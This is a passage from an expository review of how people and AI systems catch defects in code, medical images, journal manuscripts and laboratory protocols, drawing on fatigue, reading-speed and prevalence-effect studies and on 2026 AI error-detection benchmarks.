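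These percentages measure yield only for bugs that someone eventually found, and they leave out the work a person must do to sort false alarms from real defects. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. An agent with a high yield may therefore help less than expected if its comments draw the human reviewer's attention to the wrong places.

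The agents were weakest on large changes and on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code. They sometimes relied on a misleading description or comment instead of checking what the code did. In the experiments with planted defects, people also missed more delocalised defects than local ones, so a human and an automated reviewer may both overlook the same mismatch between two distant lines.

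## Fatigue, reading speed and rare targets in medical image reading

Radiologists and other trained readers search medical images all day for tumours, fractures and other abnormalities, and most of the images are normal. Later tests or symptoms often reveal how many faults the readers missed, which project histories rarely show. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed a year of breast screening in England. Screening detected cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 were diagnosed within three years after developing symptoms. The yield, which medical researchers call sensitivity, was therefore 81%. Some of the later cancers probably grew after the scan, so readers may have caught a larger share of the cancers present at the time.

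### From radar screens to reading at one's own pace

The idea that people search less well as time passes comes from radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after the first 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. Norman Mackworth then studied the problem in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a pointer for two hours. The pointer moved round a dial in small, regular jumps, and the observers had to report rare jumps that were twice as long. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this fall in detection during a continuous task the vigilance decrement.

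In Mackworth's task, the double jump was over in a moment, so an observer whose attention lapsed had no second chance to see it. A mammogram or a protocol step stays in view until the reader moves on, and the reader can go back, slow down or take a break. This should help, but only when readers notice that their attention has lapsed.

Among 608 indexed studies of vigilance, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four that tested whether the vigilance decrement occurs in real work. Two of these were on radar. The decrement appeared in the wartime study but not in a later one with 16 operators.

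Laboratory results for radiologists are mixed. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six experiments with 27 to 100 cases per session. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*, sensitivity fell during the session in two of five datasets. The largest effect came from 100 chest CT scans, where each case had many images and the experimenters limited the time for each. These conditions resemble Mackworth's more than ordinary reading does, because the reader could not slow down.

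### Reading faster than usual

One experiment directly varied the reading speed of five radiologists at a teaching hospital. The experimenters measured how long each radiologist normally took to report a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each then read 12 scans at that speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. The radiologists made six major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed (p = 0.032). Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

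This is better evidence for the speed claim than most of the software records, because the radiologists did not choose which scans to rush. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. A rough 95% confidence interval for the rise in major misses is 3 to 30 per hundred scans, and allowing for differences between the five radiologists would probably widen it. The result also fits the search formula. If we assume for simplicity that every scan had exactly one major abnormality, the formula predicts that doubling the speed raises the miss rate from 10% to 32%, compared with the observed 27%.

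Reading quickly may do less harm with simple images. In another experiment, 14 radiologists reported 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed. False alarms fell under time pressure, and nearly all the radiologists coped with half their usual time, although they said they could not have kept up that pace. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, similarly suggest that speed does little harm with one or a few images but often does harm with complex scans.

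Their own study concerned CT scans of the bowel, which radiologists search for growths called polyps. Seven radiologists at two hospitals read 5,191 of these scans. Those who spent longer on normal scans than their colleagues at the same hospital found more polyps that later procedures confirmed (p = 0.028). With only seven radiologists, the slower readers may simply have been more skilled or careful. Radiologists at one hospital averaged 34.6 minutes on a normal scan, compared with 17.4 at the other, but the slower hospital had a lower rate of confirmed polyps (9.5% against 12.2%). The hospitals had different equipment and perhaps different patients, so their times are not comparable.

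Evidence from known errors is also conflicting. Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, sorted 254 errors in images of the brain, head, neck and spine into perceptual errors (missing an abnormality) and interpretative errors (seeing it but misinterpreting it). Radiologists averaged 6.0 cases an hour on shifts with perceptual errors and 5.0 on shifts with interpretative errors. This suggests that haste may affect perception more than interpretation, but the sample contained no correctly read scans, so it can't show that faster reading causes more errors overall.

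Two comparisons that did include correctly read scans found no sign that faster reading was worse. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* reports that errors were associated with longer reading times in a comparison that covered 564 examinations with errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes the other comparison, in which radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT examinations with errors and 25.0 minutes on the comparison scans. Difficult scans, like difficult code, probably take longer and also cause more errors, which could hide any harm from hurrying.

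### Accuracy at the end of a shift

In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before a day's work and once after. They measured accuracy as the probability that a reader finds a random image with a fracture more suspicious than a random image without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average accuracy fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after, which means readers ranked 11.5% of such pairs wrongly before work and 14.8% after.

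In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2012) repeated the comparison with 44 people who looked for small growths in chest scans. Accuracy was again lower after work, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) report in the review *Fatigue in radiology* that trainees declined, from 79% to 75%, while qualified radiologists did not. The scans in the accuracy test scrolled past at a preset speed, so readers could not compensate by slowing down.

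A third experiment compared 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours with 20 rested ones from earlier studies. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that the two groups were equally accurate on major fractures (0.945 and 0.944). However, Krupinski, Schartz and colleagues (2017) found in *Effect of fatigue on reading computed tomography examination* that the rested readers spent longer on patients with more injuries, while the tired readers did not.

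The effect of a night shift was larger. In *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018) tested 12 radiologists near the end of a normal day shift and on the morning after a nine-hour night shift. In each session, each radiologist read 20 bone X-rays, 15 of them with a fracture, with no time limit.

| Outcome for all 12 readers | Near the end of a day shift | After a night shift |
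|---|---|---|
| Fractures found, out of 180 | 124 (69%) | 108 (60%) |
| False alarms, out of 60 normal images | 4 | 7 |
| Average viewing time per image | 24.8 seconds | 35.9 seconds |

Readers who had lost a night's sleep took 45% longer and still found fewer fractures, so slow reading can be a symptom of fatigue as well as a sign of care. A scientist who reads a long protocol during the day has milder fatigue, closer to that in the experiments by Krupinski and colleagues.

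Hospital records also suggest that errors increase late in long shifts. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe 8,062 images that trainees interpreted on shifts of more than ten hours. The trainees' interpretations seriously disagreed with the final report for 2% of images read in the last two hours of a shift and 1% of those read earlier.

The most worrying result on fatigue during daytime work came from bowel scans. Obaro and colleagues found that 12.3% of the first scans a radiologist read in a day led to a confirmed polyp, but only 7.6% of the fifth and later scans did. The share of tested findings that proved correct stayed near 90%, so false alarms do not explain the fall. Radiologists also sped up during the day at only one of the two hospitals.

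Even so, the 7.6% and 12.3% figures are polyps found per scan, not yields, so they depend on how many patients had polyps. Only busy days had a fifth scan, and patients on those days may have differed. Staff may also have moved urgent cases to the front, although both hospitals normally read scans in date order. Obaro and colleagues nevertheless recommend at least 20 minutes per scan and no more than four in a row without a break.

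### More than a million mammograms

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from breast screening. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial at 46 screening centres with 360 readers and 1.19 million women. Readers viewed the mammograms in batches, typically of about 35 women. In the control group, both readers viewed each batch in the same order. In the other group, the second reader reversed the order, so each woman's images came early for at least one reader or near the middle for both.

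If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, having two readers go through it in opposite orders should help, because each can catch cancers that the other missed when tired.

| Outcome | Same order | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 5,212 of 597,505 (0.87%) | 5,272 of 596,642 (0.88%) |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Disagreements between readers | 3.48% | 3.43% |

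None of the differences was significant. The trial shows that reversing the order has little or no benefit, but it does not rule out that readers tire. Suppose the share of cancers each reader found fell steadily from 90% at the start of a batch to 50% at the end, and the two readers missed cancers independently. Together they would find 89.7% of the cancers in the same order and 92.3% in opposite orders, a relative increase of only 3%. The trial's confidence interval allows an increase of up to about 6%. If each reader's share fell only from 90% to 80%, using opposite orders would add less than 0.2 percentage points.

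Comparing each reader's early and late results is a more sensitive test. The first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th woman in a batch as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). This comparison would have clearly shown a fall in yield from 90% to 50%. Between the first and 40th positions, the share of women the first reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

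A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which might be too short for performance to decline. The 2024 analysis of the trial's data therefore joined batches that a reader had completed without a break of 20 minutes or more into sessions of up to 200 women. It also added cancers diagnosed in the following three years in order to estimate yield.

| Women examined since the last break | Recalled for tests | Average time per woman |
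|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As readers worked through the list, neither the number of cancers detected nor the yield changed significantly. False alarms became less common, so overall accuracy improved, and reading became faster. The records were observational, but readers who worked in opposite orders both recalled fewer women and read faster as they went on. The change therefore can't have been due to which women were at the end of the list.

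The results make a collapse in detection after half an hour very unlikely, but a moderate decline over several hours remains possible. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by an estimated 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

Norwegian records suggest that readers find slightly fewer cancers as a batch goes on. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by position in the batch. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' summary, over the first 100 cases the number of cancers found fell by 0.2 per thousand women, or 5%, while false alarms fell by 10 per thousand, or 19%. Readers therefore avoided about 50 false alarms for each additional cancer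 they missed. The 5% fall is compatible with the English result, whose interval at 100 women runs from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Faster reading accounted for only 17% of the Norwegian fall in cancers found.

Readers may become less willing to recall women as a session goes on, which would explain both sets of results. If they start by recalling women with very faint signs, becoming stricter prevents many false alarms and misses few extra cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour this explanation over a loss of attention. They recommend that readers choose their own breaks in sessions of up to 200 women, whereas the usual advice for code review is to stop after 60 minutes. Breaks also have a drawback, since the recall rate rises again afterwards.

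The results on fatigue still seem to differ between mammograms and bowel scans. Time on task alone is unlikely to explain this, because most readers take more than two hours to read 200 mammograms. Bowel scans may be more tiring because they have far more images to search. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, accuracy tended to worsen when readers had more than 50 scans in a batch, which offers some support for this because breast MRI scans also have more images than mammograms. But the bowel study did not also have the scans read in reverse order, so its result could be due to differences between patients.

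Each scan, even a bowel scan, is a separate case that readers can forget when they open the next. In this respect, 200 mammograms are more like 200 short protocols than one protocol of 200 steps. The screening results are relevant to fatigue but not to protocol length, because readers did not have to compare the first woman's images with the last woman's.

### When targets are rare

Mammogram readers spend nearly all their time on images without cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per thousand women screened in North America. Laboratory searches typically have a target in half of the images, so Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested what happens when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one,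 and 30% when only 1% did. The tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

A common explanation is that people raise their threshold for reporting a target when most images have none. In signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such decisions, each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence, and the viewer reports a target if the evidence exceeds a threshold. If viewers can still distinguish targets from other things as well as before, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% means the threshold rose by 0.95 standard deviations.

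For example, suppose that false alarms were also 7% at the old threshold, an invented figure. With 10 targets in 1,000 images, the two thresholds give:

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targets missed | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| False alarms | 69.3 | 7.5 |
| Total mistakes | 70.0 | 10.5 |

The new threshold cuts total mistakes by 85%, so the shift is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad. It becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as when the target is a cancer or a weapon. At these figures, the shift prevents about 27 false alarms for each extra target missed.

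When targets are rare, people may need stronger evidence before they report one, and they may also give up sooner on each image. The model that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues apply to mammography includes both changes. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people disengage from the task more often when targets are rare. The remedy depends on the cause, because encouraging people to report weaker suspicions will not help if they were not paying attention to the image.

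*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners as well as in students in laboratories, and that drivers notice road hazards less often when the hazards are rare. Expertise therefore does not prevent the effect, although it might be smaller in experts.

Slowing down may not be enough to stop people missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was using short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. The failure of slower responses suggests that reviewers can spend more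 time on a page without spending more time searching it.

The prevalence effect means that the share of defects a reviewer catches depends on how common they are. If Wolfe's rates applied to protocol steps, a reviewer of 1,000 steps would miss 35 defects if the text contained 500, and three if it contained 10. The reviewer would still miss fewer defects in the cleaner text, but at a 7% miss rate would have missed fewer than one. Better writing would therefore reduce missed defects by less than if the miss rate were constant.

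The effect could also mean that experiments with planted defects overestimate how many defects reviewers catch in practice. Dunsmore's students had so many defects to find that the first few would have kept them expecting more, whereas a reviewer who has approved 20 sound protocols in a row has learned to expect none. Nobody knows how large the effect is for protocols, where a reader has to follow a procedure and not just look for an object, but it has appeared in tasks as different as finding letters, searching baggage and examining skin lesions.

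### Workload limits and inserted test images

Some workplaces try to prevent these problems by limiting how much one person reads. In the United States, the law limits the workload of cytology screeners, who examine cell samples such as cervical smears under a microscope. Regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 allow each person at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The maximum is proportionally lower for people who screen for less than eight hours, so someone who screens for four hours may read at most 50. The rule therefore also limits speed, because screeners must average at least 4.8 minutes a slide. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum, not a target, and laboratories must set each screener's own limit according to performance.

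The bowel scans and the hurried CT readings support the idea of such a limit, but neither suggests a specific number for slides. None of the four real-world vigilance studies that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found was about slide screening. Numerical limits are also hard to derive from error records. At one American medical centre, neuroradiologists made 1.59 known errors per thousand examinations on shifts with up to 26 examinations and 2.58 on busier shifts. Analysts chose 26 because it separated the two groups best, but searching for the best cutoff will produce one even if errors rise gradually.

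As another safeguard, airport security software adds images of fake weapons or explosives to X-rays of real bags, and screeners who miss one find out afterwards. Supervisors can calculate a yield without knowing how many real threats passed through. A screener who finds 16 of 20 fakes has a yield of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. If the screener finds 160 of 200, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%. One person may take weeks to see that many fakes, so the method is better for measuring average performance than for detecting a bad afternoon.

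Researchers have used these images to test limits on working time. European rules require baggage screeners to take a break from the screen every 20 to 30 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study at an international airport in which one group of screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time and another worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them. The two groups detected the same share of the fake threats, but detection declined with time on task when bags came quickly. The study had only 22 screeners, so it could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

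It is less clear whether the fakes also keep people attentive. Putting 20 fakes in 1,000 bags raises the share of bags with a target to only about 2%, close to the level at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. Making targets common enough to prevent the effect would require reviewers to spend much of the working day on fakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity in simulated breast screening over having two people read every image. Inserted cases are easier to justify as a way to measure yield than as a replacement for the second reader, who also examines the real cases.

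## Studies of scientists checking papers and protocols

Scientists who review papers for journals are checking long technical documents. The parts of a paper depend on one another, like those of a protocol and unlike the mammograms in a batch. Journal reviewers also choose their own pace. But their job is to advise an editor on whether to publish, and they can often do that without finding every error.

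### Time spent on a journal review

A journal review usually takes about two hours. Moher (2025), in *How to peer review a manuscript*, cites a survey in which 234 reviewers for the American Journal of Public Health reported a median of 2.4 hours. In a trial at the British Medical Journal (BMJ), reviewers with no special training averaged 109 minutes, according to the 2016 systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

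Reviewers who spend longer seem to write better reviews, up to a point. *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?* (Black, van Rooyen and colleagues, 1998) compared the time spent on reviews for the BMJ with the ratings that editors and authors gave them. Ratings rose with time up to three hours, but not beyond that.

The BMJ's rating scale covers such things as how well the reviewer discusses the paper's methods and whether the comments are constructive and well supported. It does not measure how many errors the reviewer finds, so a reviewer who spent a fourth hour checking the arithmetic in a table and found one more error might get the same score.

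Comparing long reviews with short ones also means comparing different people, as in the industrial records of code review. Callaham and Waeckerle, in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), examined editors' ratings of 2,220 reviews. Ratings correlated at 0.41 for reviews by the same person but only 0.12 for reviews of the same manuscript. If the people who take four hours tend to be less experienced, the limit at three hours could hide a benefit from the extra time.

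### Errors planted in manuscripts

The BMJ has also planted errors in papers to see what its reviewers miss. In an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, Godlee, Gale and Martyn report adding eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sending it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two of the eight weaknesses (25%), and nobody commented on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

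The paper was apparently very short. Pannell Discussions' *388. Reviewing journal articles* (2023) quotes an account of what seems to be the same test, in which the BMJ's editors describe a 600-word study. With eight errors, that is one every 75 words. Reviewers could read such a text several times in half an hour, so its length and a lack of time are unlikely reasons for missing six of the eight errors. The prevalence effect is also an unlikely reason, because errors were so common.

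Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they thought they had found enough errors to reject the paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer later recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. Such a report may include fewer of the planted errors than the reviewer could have found.

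Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial with about 600 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer was to review three papers over several months, all with nine major and five minor errors planted in them. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-study package to use at home, and a control group got no training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, in the first paper.

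| Average number of major errors found, out of 9 | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, 2–3 months after training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.96 (33%) | 3.14 (35%) |
| Third paper, about 6 months later | 2.71 (30%) | 3.18 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

Training helped reviewers find almost one more major error in the second paper. By the third, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The number of errors found also depended on the paper, since the untrained group found 0.58 more in the third than in the second. Dropouts also affect comparisons over time, because the reviewers who continued were somewhat better. They had found an average of 2.67 errors in the first paper, compared with 2.11 for those who completed only that review.

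The two trained groups found 39% and 47% more major errors in the second paper than the untrained group did, with little extra time. Trained reviewers averaged 117 minutes a paper and untrained ones 109, which is not a significant difference. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones and still found at least as many errors in it. The third paper's errors may have been easier to spot, but the training result suggests that how many errors reviewers found depended heavily on knowing what to look for.

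The trial also shows that ratings poorly reflect how many errors reviewers find. The home-study group found 47% more errors than the control group, but its reviews scored only 0.29 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, less than the 0.4 points the researchers had chosen as the smallest difference that would matter to editors. Ratings could therefore stop rising after three hours even while reviewers go on finding errors. Trials that measure only ratings may also miss a benefit. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) randomly assigned some new reviewers at an emergency medicine journal to work with an experienced mentor on their first three reviews, and the quality of their reviews did not improve.

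More time might therefore have raised the yield in the BMJ trial, but the trial can't show by how much because reviewers chose how long to spend. If 109 minutes gives a yield of 24%, the search formula predicts that reaching 50% would take about four and a half hours. It would probably take longer, since more time doesn't make up for missing knowledge.

Biased assignment of patients was a major error in all three papers, and the one reviewers detected most often in each. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall, even though they had less reason to stop early because they had not found enough to condemn the paper. The comparison is partly circular, because people who notice few errors are less likely to reject a paper. Even so, it suggests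 that stopping early only partly explains why reviewers found so few errors.

Journals partly make up for this by getting more than one review, usually two or three according to Pannell Discussions. If each reviewer independently finds 29% of the major errors, two would find 49% and three would find 64%, though overlap in what they find probably makes the real figures lower.

Reviewers also miss many naturally occurring problems. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. These deficiencies are often omissions, such as not saying how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Reviewers and editors do notice omissions, however. Purcell and Davidoff (also in the Peer Review Congress abstracts) compared the submitted and published versions of seven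 medical articles and found 206 substantive changes. Of these, 46% supplied missing information and only 7% corrected inaccuracies. The count excludes problems nobody noticed, so it can't show whether omissions are easier or harder to find than inaccuracies.

### How quickly AI systems write protocols

The journal trials tested people on accounts of finished research, not on protocols still to be carried out, so they don't show how many defects a scientist would find in a protocol of a given length. The time needed to write a protocol is better documented, and is now much shorter than the time reviewers spend on a paper.

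The agent tested by Angelopoulos and colleagues took about three minutes on the seven-task colour-mixing plan. It averaged nearly seven minutes (410 seconds) on a 15-task plan for purifying a drug compound by crystallisation. Both times work out to just under half a minute per task, although different language models wrote the two plans. The average cost was $0.50 for the first plan and $1.10 for the second.

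Even a plan with 15 tasks gives a reviewer a lot to check, because each task contains many settings. Entering the crystallisation plan by hand would take at least 3,800 clicks and keystrokes, compared with about 140 when the agent enters most of it. Scientists who enter every value have a chance to think about each one, while those who type a short request first see most of the values when reviewing the result. These plans were for simulated laboratories, and none had more than 15 tasks, so the writing times may not hold for a protocol with hundreds of steps.

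The agent's main fault was making assumptions instead of asking the scientist. The request for the crystallisation plan did not specify what to optimise. On its first attempt, the agent chose only crystal yield, whereas the original laboratory's plan also optimised purity and the removal of impurities. The agent also let the shaking speed vary, although the original plan kept it constant. When the researchers gave the agent a tool for asking questions, it identified the missing goals and asked about them before writing the plan.

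Automatic checks did not catch these assumptions. The laboratory software tests whether a plan refers to real devices and keeps each value within its permitted range, but a plan with the wrong goal can pass both tests. In another task, weighing a small vial, the agent assumed that the balance did not need zeroing, and the researchers still counted all ten of its plans as correct. A reviewer reading such a plan would see a sensible list of steps and would have to think of zeroing the balance unprompted.

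### What automated checkers catch

AI systems can also do some of the checking. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well these systems find planted errors, one in psychology papers and the other in biology protocols. Neither benchmark included human reviewers, so they can't show whether AI systems find more errors than a scientist would.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten published psychology papers. The first errors were too easy for the AI systems to find, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting information as well as altering it. In one paper, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measurement.

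The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors at a cost of about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Litvak cites a similar test across eight subject areas in which the best setup caught 71.6% of planted errors. Both of the best results are far above the 29% that BMJ reviewers caught, but the comparison is unfair because the errors and fields were different, and the BMJ reviewers had to judge a paper, which gave them little reason to list everything wrong with it.

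All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. One paper originally stated that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and said whether they had registered their plans in advance. Litvak deleted these statements, and no system noted that they were missing. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those with favorable results.

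The seven misses also show that the systems tended to miss the same errors. Litvak lists results for eleven systems or settings. If each had missed errors independently at its own overall rate, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would be about 0.02%, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Combining different systems still helped much more than running the same model three times, which caught no additional errors.

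Litvak did not count false alarms, which affect how much time such a tool saves. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. If each caught error took one comment, about 44 comments per paper concerned something else. Some of these probably identified real problems in the original papers, and others were probably wrong. At two minutes per comment, a scientist would need about 100 minutes to check the average of 51 comments per paper, nearly as long as BMJ reviewers took to review a whole paper. The eleven listed results contain 3,641 comments, so catching 93 errors instead of 71 could mean sorting through seven times as many comments, less any duplicates.

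Checking time was also short for the benchmark itself. An AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of those decisions by hand. Litvak calls verification the bottleneck for this work and in general. The systems ran between March and June 2026, and developers have released better models since, so the overlap between systems will probably outlast their ranking.

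The benchmark by Li and colleagues is closer to the task of approving a protocol. The AI system must name the kind of defect in each of the 2,000 altered protocols and repair it. Two language models scored each repair as complete, partly correct or failed, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Biologists rescored 30% of the answers, and their average scores were within two points of the models'.

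The table compares Claude Opus 5, the language model that correctly named the most defects on its own, with the researchers' own system, LabCompiler. LabCompiler uses a weaker language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but checks each repair and retries up to 12 times if necessary. The version shown also uses lessons stored from 400 practice cases.

| Kind of defect | Claude Opus 5: named correctly | Claude Opus 5: repair score | LabCompiler: named correctly | LabCompiler: repair score |
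|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter or reagent | 79.4% | 61.2 | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Missing step | 78.4% | 38.9 | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Inconsistency between distant steps | 54.4% | 56.2 | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4% | 25.3 | 64.2% | 35.3 |

Inconsistencies between distant steps, the delocalised defects in this benchmark, were hard to classify. The language models working alone classified them correctly in only 38% to 54% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing among the four kinds. But a model can detect a defect and still misclassify it. If step 4 prepares 72 samples and step 200 supplies reagent for 60, a model might label the second number a wrong parameter and still correct it. This may be why the repair scores for inconsistencies were relatively high. The correct value also appears elsewhere in the protocol, so a system that detects the conflict can often work out the repair.

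By contrast, the systems usually recognised that a step was missing but often failed to restore it properly, presumably because the text no longer contained the details. Vague instructions, such as adding "an appropriate amount of buffer", scored lowest for repair, probably for the same reason. When the evidence doesn't settle a scientific question, LabCompiler is designed to leave it to a person.

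Repeated checking helped most where the protocol itself contained useful clues. In a test on 400 of the altered protocols, Li and colleagues compared a single attempt with the full cycle of checking and retrying, without the stored lessons. The repair score rose by 10.4 points for inconsistencies between distant steps and 9.1 for wrong parameters or reagents, but only 3.3 for vague instructions and 1.7 for missing steps. If people are similar, a second reading would help a scientist catch conflicting quantities more than fill in something the author left out.

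Li and colleagues sort these results by kind of defect, not by protocol length, so the results don't show whether defects are harder to find in longer protocols. Every test protocol also contains a defect, whereas some real protocols are sound. The scores therefore don't reflect the time a scientist would waste if a checker raised false alarms on sound protocols.

Stored lessons helped even more with the 259 natural errors from student competition teams, raising the share that LabCompiler named correctly from 54.4% to 76.8% and the repair score from 45.8 to 55.5. Many of its corrections were still incomplete or wrong, so a scientist who relied on the system would have to review them along with the rest of the protocol.

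## Applying the findings to long machine-written protocols

Applying the evidence from code, medical images and scientific papers to machine-written protocols takes an argument with five premises:

1. A protocol step can stand in for some number of lines of code.
2. A scientist's attention behaves like a programmer's.
3. Protocols and code have their defects spread and hidden in similar ways.
4. Machine-written text has a similar mix of defects to text that people write.
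5. The time scientists have for reading does not grow with the amount that machines write.

If all five held, a laboratory could copy a limit such as 200 lines an hour and expect its scientists to catch about the same share of defects as programmers do. The weaker claim, that hurried scientists miss a larger share of defects, requires only that people read protocols and code in somewhat similar ways and that defects are hidden in somewhat similar ways in both. It doesn't require converting lines to steps. Whether scientists will be hurried depends on how much reading time they have.

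### Converting lines into steps

A step can contain one decision or many. According to *PRISM*, "Seal the plate" can require a robotic laboratory to fetch the plate, carry it to a sealing machine and operate the machine. Qiu and colleagues' system turned "Medium is changed every other day" into separate instructions to remove the old liquid, add new liquid from a particular bottle and return the dish to the incubator. The sentence gave no volume, so the software left it blank. A scientist who counts the sentence as one step could approve it in seconds without noticing that nobody has decided how much liquid to add.

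At a limit of 200 lines an hour, reviewing the 240-step plate assay would take 2.4 hours if a step is worth two lines, and 24 hours if it is worth 20. The software records give no reason to prefer either figure, and lines of code are themselves uneven, as the fast inspections at Aetna showed.

A better unit might be the number of items to check, such as quantities, times, temperatures, materials and references to other steps. Repeated transfers to 17 wells would then count as one item, and a dense sentence would count as several. A laboratory would still have to measure its own review speed in these units, much as Fagan told teams to base their schedules on their own history.

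### How scientists read

In tasks as different as checking code and reading CT scans, people miss more when they read faster, so the same is probably true of protocols. The size of the effect is less certain, partly because scientists routinely adapt published methods to their own experiments and may already know much of the text.

If 180 of the assay's 240 steps matched a trusted method word for word, the scientist could skip them and spend a minute on each of the other 60. The search formula then gives a yield of 37% on the new steps after an hour, compared with 11% if the scientist spread the hour over the whole protocol. Software would have to check the match, because someone who recognises a method may not notice that one number has changed.

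Skipping familiar steps is also risky when a new step means the old ones need to change. If someone doubles the number of samples in step 4, the reagent volume in step 200 becomes wrong even though nobody has touched it. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can handle such effects. They compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had modified for real experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. Claude Opus 5, the best of nine models, earned 59% of the available credit. Even its best answer out of ten on each task missed about a quarter of the credit on average. The researchers did not test people, and they chose difficult tasks, so models may do better on routine changes. But the result is a reason not to assume that an AI system that has adapted a familiar method has also corrected everything the change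 affects.

Scientists may miss some defects however much time they have. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test based on 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. The scientists introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results, and 12 other experts with PhDs tried to work out what had gone wrong. The 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. These experts knew how the experiment had failed, which a scientist approving a new protocol does not. The questions deliberately relied on unpublished, hands-on knowledge, so most defects are probably easier to find. For defects that do require such knowledge, adding a reviewer with the right experience may help more than giving the first reviewer another hour.

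### Where the defects are

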